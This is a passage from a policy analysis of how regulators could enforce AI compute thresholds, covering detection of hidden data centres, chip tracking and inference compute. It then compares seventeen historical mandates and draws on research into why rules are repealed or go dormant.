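Regulators can already find most of the companies that train models above 10^26 operations. A lower threshold would bring in smaller computing sites, which are easier to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to escape detection. The paper focuses on international agreements, where a government might want to hide a data centre, but the physical limits on detection also apply to a national regulator.

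The table combines their findings with the formula above, assuming 40 percent utilisation and training at a single site. It measures sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Size of site | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100 equivalents | About 10 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size |
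| 1,000 H100 equivalents | About 1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100 equivalents | About 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | A unit that fits inside a 12-metre container |

Reaching 10^26 within a year at a single site therefore requires a site that satellites can usually detect. At 10^25, the site would need only a tenth of the chips and would look like many ordinary buildings. In the main test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. A determined government might also be able to conceal a site much larger than 10 MW.

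The number of data centres to search also rises steeply when smaller ones are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Sales records fill part of the gap. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Some of these may be in China, where smugglers have supplied large numbers of restricted chips.

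For a state such as New York, hidden data centres are a smaller problem than this suggests. The companies with more than $500 million in revenue are well known, and they would have little reason to hide a training run just to avoid publishing a safety framework. The state's main difficulty is finding out what happens inside companies it already supervises. Regulators enforcing a rule that covered every developer above 10^25 FLOP would face both problems.

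### More models above the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers over time. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that trains a model with 10^25 operations today will reach 10^26 in about 20 months. Cheaper chips also let smaller companies reach a threshold that only the largest could once afford to reach.

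The states' revenue threshold limits this growth, because a small company that crosses 10^26 doesn't have to register or publish a framework. Revenue is also easier to verify than compute, since companies keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. But the threshold leaves out a developer that has raised billions from investors and sold very little. Europe has no revenue threshold, so its AI Office will probably have to supervise more developers as compute gets cheaper. Ansari cites a proposal to raise Europe's compute threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. This would leave the office with fewer developers to supervise, but it would also exempt some models that the law now covers.

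Developers already on the list will also have to publish more reports as they release more models, because all three states require a report from large developers for each new or substantially modified frontier model. An office with a few specialists could soon have more reports than it can read carefully. It would then have to choose which ones to neglect, like the overloaded agencies that Knill and colleagues studied.

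### Compute for running models

Training compute is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when they run it, either letting it work longer on each problem or having it produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British thresholds and found that none of them accounts for this use of compute.

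As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one system might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computation for each answer. The second system would be well below both the European and the state thresholds. Its developer might not be trying to avoid the law, since this can be a cheaper way to build a good product. Developers can also stay under a threshold on purpose, in several ways. In either case, regulators would see perfect compliance from developers whose models they had meant to cover.

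Lawmakers could extend the rules to the compute that developers use to run models, but that compute is harder to monitor. In a large training run, one customer uses thousands of chips for months. Running a model can involve millions of short requests from different people, and inspecting them would reveal what those people were asking. If someone has downloaded a model to their own computer, there may be no provider to ask for records. Ansari found that commercial companies already have the basic technology for 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor or control running models. But this technology mostly helps when the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 methods would be adequate against a government determined to cheat.

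The state laws address part of this problem by covering some of what developers do with models after training. In California and New York, large developers have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is sensible because a company may give its own staff a more powerful model, with fewer safeguards, than the one it sells to the public. But developers write the summaries themselves, and neither law defines when internal use is "extensive" enough to require its own safety review.

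### Proposals for stricter rules

At the end of October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, that would go further than the state law about to take effect. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, which would bring in well-funded companies with little revenue. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, reports that these companies would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices and risk assessments.

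The bill would also let DIGIT limit the compute that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. No state has the means to enforce such a limit today. DIGIT would need to track a company's compute use in real time, including in data centres outside New York. Cloud records and the examiners could help, but a company that used its own chips would control most of the evidence.

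The examiners would do more to close New York's enforcement gap than more reports would. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that the state needs experts with the same technical background as company researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them". He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to information.

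Congress has several proposals of its own. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. An inspector could partly check this by asking for a demonstration. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would let federal officials ask for a model's code, training data and weights, much more than the states can demand. But Kwon and Casper note that officials would already have to know which company to ask, and could enforce the law only when a company released its system to outsiders.

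Federal legislation could also replace the state laws. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. Developers have a reason to support some national rule, since deadlines now differ by state. But the three state laws are similar enough that Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

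Full licensing of developers is so far only a proposal from researchers and campaigners. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several plans for international agreements. Two of them, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations and ban training above 10^27. Both would also regulate computing clusters above a certain speed, which is 10^17 operations per second (about 100 H100 chips) in *A Narrow Path* and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s in Aguirre's plan. A third plan, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

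No satellite could find such small clusters, so these plans would depend on tracking chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible for new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the specialised memory that AI chips need. Older chips would be harder to control, because their owners would have to declare them or an authority would have to find them. Their study leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which they say could stop such a system before the technical ones do.

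## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments reversed 11 of the 17 mandates in the table below, but widespread disobedience preceded only four of those reversals. Times run from adoption unless otherwise noted. The table leaves out the state laws on frontier developers and Europe's duties for general-purpose models because they are too new to have an outcome.

| Mandate | Parties covered | Independent evidence of compliance | Other governments needed | Who bore the cost | Time to outcome | Outcome | Strongest cause besides weak enforcement |
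|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alcohol prohibition | All makers and sellers | Little | States | Sellers, drinkers | 14 years | Repealed | Need for tax revenue |
| US 55 mph limit | All drivers | Little; states measured speeds | States | Drivers, especially in the West | 13 years to exception, 22 to repeal | Weakened, then repealed | Change of party |
| Canadian long-gun registry | Most of 2.46 million gun owners | Little | Provinces | Owners, taxpayers | 16 years | Repealed | Change of party |
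| US seat-belt interlock | Car makers | Strong for makers, none for drivers | None | Drivers | 14 months after taking effect | Repealed | Inconvenience |
| US company-owner register | Tens of millions of companies | Little | None | Small businesses | 4 years | Nearly all exempted | Change of party |
| US order on AI compute (2023) | A handful of developers, plus cloud companies | None | None | AI and cloud companies | 15 months | Revoked | Change of party |
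| US reports on business purchases | Most businesses | Strong; buyers reported on sellers | None | Small businesses | About a year | Repealed before it applied | Paperwork |
| US $600 platform threshold | Platforms; 44 million forms | Strong; platforms reported on sellers | None | Platforms, casual sellers | 4 years | Postponed, then repealed | Burden on casual sellers |
| Indian permission for AI models | Platforms, undefined | None | None | Start-ups | 2 weeks | Withdrawn | Industry anger |
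| US AI Diffusion Rule | Chip exporters and buyers worldwide | Untested | Foreign governments | Exporters, foreign buyers | 4 months | Withdrawn before it applied | Change of party |
| Colorado AI law (2024) | Developers and users in many industries | Little | None | Businesses, state agencies | 2 years | Replaced by a weaker law before it applied | Compliance cost |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Providers of high-risk systems | Little; standards missing | Member states | Companies | 2 years | Postponed | Compliance cost |
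| US REAL ID | Holders of about 290 million cards | Strong; officers see the cards | States | States, travellers | 20 years | Enforced after delays | States' need for usable cards |
| US hobby drone register | At least 760,000 owners | Little | Local police | Hobbyists | 17 months to court ruling | Struck down, restored the same year | Legal defect, then low cost |
| Quebec long-gun registry | Owners of about 1.3 million guns | Little | None | Owners | In force since 2018 | Kept | Provincial support |
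| Canadian handgun register | Owners of 1.2 million guns, including other restricted types | Little | Provinces | Owners | Handguns listed since 1934 | Kept | Familiarity |
| US chip controls on China | A few chipmakers, many buyers | Little | Foreign governments | Chinese buyers, chipmakers | Several years | Loosened, then tightened | Rivalry with China |

### Rules that people never had a chance to break

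Evasion can't explain why governments abandoned the reports on business purchases, the $600 threshold, the AI Diffusion Rule or Colorado's AI law, because none of these had applied yet. India's permission requirement lasted only two weeks. The company-owner register and the 2023 order on AI compute did apply to some companies, but nobody established how many disobeyed.

Limited capacity may lead to reversal when an unprepared authority delays a rule and so gives opponents time. There is better evidence for this link than for the one a defender of the claim might propose, that governments foresaw the evasion and retreated early. Governments postponed four of the mandates in the table. They later reversed the $600 threshold and Colorado's law and enforced REAL ID, but have yet to apply the European duties. These delays were only partly due to the authorities' lack of preparation, since companies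 and taxpayers also wanted more time.

The rules that people broke openly lasted longest before repeal. Prohibition, the speed limit and the long-gun registry each lasted more than a decade. But a rule has to last for a while before many people can evade it, so this pattern doesn't show that evasion protects a rule. A fairer comparison would include only rules that had already lasted some time.

Eight of the mandates were in force for at least three years, counting REAL ID from when federal buildings began rejecting cards. There is good evidence of widespread non-compliance with five: Prohibition, the speed limit, the long-gun registry, the handgun register and the chip controls. Governments repealed three of these five and none of the other three. We would expect this pattern if the claim were true, but if non-compliance had no effect on repeal, all three repeals would still fall among these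 five about 18 percent of the time. Eight hand-picked cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### What set the surviving rules apart

Independent evidence of compliance did not protect mandates from reversal. Four mandates provided for strong evidence of this kind, and governments reversed three of them. These were the interlock, where the evidence covered only manufacturers, and two tax rules that Congress repealed before they produced any evidence. Quebec's registry, the handgun register and the drone register all survived, although they relied on information from owners.

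The number of people or companies covered also doesn't distinguish the mandates that survived from those that didn't. REAL ID survived even though it affected far more people than the long-gun registry, and the 2023 order on AI compute was revoked even though it covered only a small group of companies.

Dependence on other governments seems to matter more. The three mandates that governments repealed after more than a decade all relied on states or provinces, many of which came to oppose them. A hostile state can resist in ways an ordinary violator can't, by withdrawing its police, adjusting its measurements or asking the national legislature for a weaker rule. Quebec's government, by contrast, wanted a registry and ran its own. REAL ID also met resistance from states, but the federal government could enforce it at airports without their help.

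The burden on each person also matters, though it doesn't explain every outcome. Registering a drone was cheap and quick, whereas the interlock bothered drivers on every trip. But a simple company could also report its owners quickly, and the Treasury still exempted every American company. The chip controls mainly shut out Chinese buyers, who have little support in Congress.

The strongest competing explanation is a change of party or administration for five of the 11 reversals, and cost or inconvenience for another five. For Prohibition, the remaining case, it is that Congress wanted the tax revenue from legal alcohol.

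### How far each case followed the causal chain

Only Prohibition clearly followed every step in the predicted order, and even there, harsh enforcement as well as evasion turned people against the ban.

Most of the other cases did not reach the second step, in which evasion makes the rule seem futile. The speed limit stayed popular for years despite mass speeding, and the gaps in Canada's handgun register did little to discredit it. Chip smuggling convinced people that the controls were failing, but politicians responded by demanding stricter ones.

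Opposition also often began before evasion could have caused it, as with Canada's long-gun registry and REAL ID. The speed limit fits the claim somewhat better because speeding contributed to the conflict between the states and the federal government, although enforcement triggered that conflict.

### Why famous cases mislead

We can't infer how often mandates fail from the share of reversals in the table, 11 out of 17. Suppose that 100 mandates have a capacity gap, and that governments repeal ten of them while the other 90 go dormant or become enforceable. If historians write about nine of the ten repeals but only one in 20 of the other cases, a reader will find nine repeals and four or five of the others. Repeals will make up about two-thirds of the known cases, nearly the same share as in the table, even though governments repealed only 10 percent of the mandates.

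The opposite bias affects what people believe about government programmes. In his Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik said that people think programmes last forever because they notice Social Security and the interstate highways but not the programmes that ended. Millions of recipients keep a lasting benefit in public view, but no similar group draws attention to a mandate that nobody enforces.

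Repeals can go unnoticed too. Scheffler (2024) studied what he calls the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, provisions that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back. Some never took effect, and others disappeared with very little publicity. A count based on famous disputes will therefore miss some reversals as well as most dormant rules.

The cases are also geographically biased. Twelve of the 17 mandates are American federal or state rules, and Patashnik argues that the American system gives opponents unusually many places to challenge a policy. The same rules might have lasted longer in a country where one party controls the legislature and courts rarely intervene.

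### How long laws and programmes last

Larger samples reduce these problems because researchers choose the cases by a rule instead of by reputation. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied American domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. According to Patashnik, they found that a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. If that risk is constant, 34 to 40 percent of programmes change substantially or end within ten years. They also found that changes in the partisan make-up of Congress affected which programmes survived.

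State policies adopted by referendum seem to last much longer. According to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies that had been the subject of close referendums in American states since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing policies that passed with those that failed within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely decides votes that close, so the two groups should be otherwise similar.

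Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in place 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. These figures differ from Berry's partly because of how the outcomes are defined, since a programme can change substantially without disappearing.

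Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention to a policy after the vote. He found no evidence that people changed their minds because of how a policy worked, or that policies built their own support. The pattern was similar for policies of different political leanings, though the study doesn't isolate the effect of a new party taking power.

This explanation suggests that weak enforcement could endanger a rule by drawing attention to it. Shootings by Prohibition agents, annual speed tests and audits of the Canadian registry all kept the rules in the news, while an unenforced rule that nobody discusses may be quite safe from repeal. But Freitas-Groff did not test whether visible enforcement problems shorten a policy's life.

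### When legislatures repeal and amend laws

Congress repeals few major laws. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, identified 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) explains that they found these repeals in old newspapers, reference books and other texts. Their list therefore also favours repeals that people noticed at the time. They then used survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live, to estimate what makes repeal more likely.

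Partisan factors had the largest effects. A repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as with the Republicans who took control in 1995. For that Congress, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

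Tax laws were among the most likely to be reversed, which is consistent with the two reversals of payment reporting. Laws passed for a war often ended soon after it.

In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa summarises the book he wrote with Birkhead about repeals. Using every bill introduced over 60 years, they found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. One reason is that lawmakers can trade favours while drafting a new law, but a repeal offers them little to trade. They also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix problems, a justification Ragusa dismisses as "cheap talk". If he is right, politicians who call a mandate unenforceable often have other reasons for opposing it.

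Several cases don't fit this partisan account well. No new majority had taken over when Congress ended the interlock or Colorado replaced its AI law. Another example, from Econlib, is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, a health benefits expansion that Congress repealed in 1989, a year after passing it. When a law quickly angers the people it covers, legislators may repeal or replace it even without a change in party control.

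A law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then falls, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*. Prohibition, the speed limit and the long-gun registry all lasted longer than that before they were repealed. The figures are for Congress, however, and the registry was Canadian. Years of evasion may have worn down the support that usually protects an old law. The three cases could also be famous because such late repeals are rare.

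These findings apply to formal repeals by Congress. A president can revoke an order, and an agency can withdraw a regulation or decline to enforce it, without a new law. Executive action accounted for four of the 11 reversals in the table, including the exemption for American companies. Estimates based on statutes therefore probably understate the risk of reversal for mandates that rest on executive action.

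Amendments are more common than repeals and harder to interpret, because they can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend a significant law if different parties had controlled the branches of government when the law passed, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. A diverse coalition is less able than a strong, united one to write a law that protects its preferences, because it has to make compromises that later Congresses reopen.

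This can be consistent with Ragusa and Birkhead's finding, which Patashnik cited, that laws passed by one party alone face a greater risk of repeal, because a party that controls the whole government can still pass a law with the other party's votes. In a follow-up project, Maltzman and Shipan found that laws that were less divisive when they passed lasted longer. The most durable laws may therefore be those written by a party that controls the whole government and accepted by many of its opponents.

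### The missing measure of enforcement capacity

None of these four bodies of research measures enforcement capacity. The nearest substitute is a law's complexity, which Maltzman and Shipan examined in their follow-up project. They found that complex laws didn't last as long as simple ones. Complex laws are often harder to enforce, but they are also more expensive to obey and give lawmakers more details to argue about.

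The same project raises the possibility that low compliance is sometimes a result of a coming reversal rather than its cause. Maltzman and Shipan reason that people won't invest in complying with a law if they expect Congress to repeal or revise it. TSA saw something similar when travellers put off getting REAL ID cards because they expected another extension.

Researchers could test the claim properly by linking data on capacity gaps to data on repeals. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues measured capacity gaps in 21 countries, but they counted the policies in place and did not track what happened to each one. The studies of repeal follow individual laws but contain no information on inspectors, budgets or evidence. Linked data would show whether a law with a large capacity gap is more likely to be repealed than a similar law with a small one, after accounting for party control and cost.

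### How often rules go dormant

Labour law offers the broadest evidence that strict rules can coexist with weak enforcement. In *Enforcement matters*, Kanbur and Ronconi (2018) compared many countries and found that those with stricter labour laws tended to enforce them less. Their enforcement measures combine inspections with penalties, according to a summary on VoxEU. They measured strictness with an index of each country's employment law, based on World Bank data for 2011.

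The World Economic Forum's *How history affects labour regulations?* (2015) reports that the pattern remains after allowing for income per person. Venezuela and Angola had protective laws with very little enforcement or compliance, while Canada and New Zealand had less protective laws with high enforcement and compliance. Immordino and Pagano, by contrast, found that environmental rules were laxer in more corrupt countries. Some governments apparently adapt their rules to what they can enforce, while others keep ambitious rules they don't enforce.

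The labour data don't show how many of these laws had once been enforced, how long they stayed dormant or how many governments repealed them. The penalty measure also relies partly on the minimum and maximum fines set by law, which may differ greatly from what violators pay. A later review, *Measuring Effective Labour Regulation in the Less Developed World* (Ronconi and Raphael, 2026), describes research on the politics of labour enforcement as "still heavily underdeveloped".

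Criminal law also contains many dormant rules. Heritage Foundation's *Time to Prune the Tree*, which argues for repealing unnecessary offences, puts the number of American federal criminal laws at more than 4,000 and considers many obsolete. Kaufman, in *Dangerous 'Dead Crimes' That Are Still on the Books*, describes research by the lawyer Joel S. Johnson on rarely prosecuted offences such as swearing. Johnson warns that these laws still allow arbitrary or biased prosecutions.

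A rule that an authority can't enforce against everyone can still be a serious threat to someone who attracts its attention, as happened with draft registration. In the early 1980s, about 674,000 young American men had illegally failed to register. One of them, David Wayte, repeatedly wrote to the government to say that he never would, and it eventually prosecuted him. The Supreme Court rejected his argument that the government was punishing him for his letters.

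Many old offences probably went dormant because society changed, not because the police lacked the means to enforce them. They are therefore weak evidence about what happens when regulators lack the capacity to enforce a new mandate.

No one has a good estimate of how often such mandates go dormant instead of being repealed. Producing one would require a list of mandates, a record of how well authorities enforced each over time, and the date of any repeal. Researchers don't even have a definitive count of federal crimes. Environmental law has grown rapidly while administrative budgets have stayed flat, which suggests that neglect is more common than repeal but doesn't show by how much.
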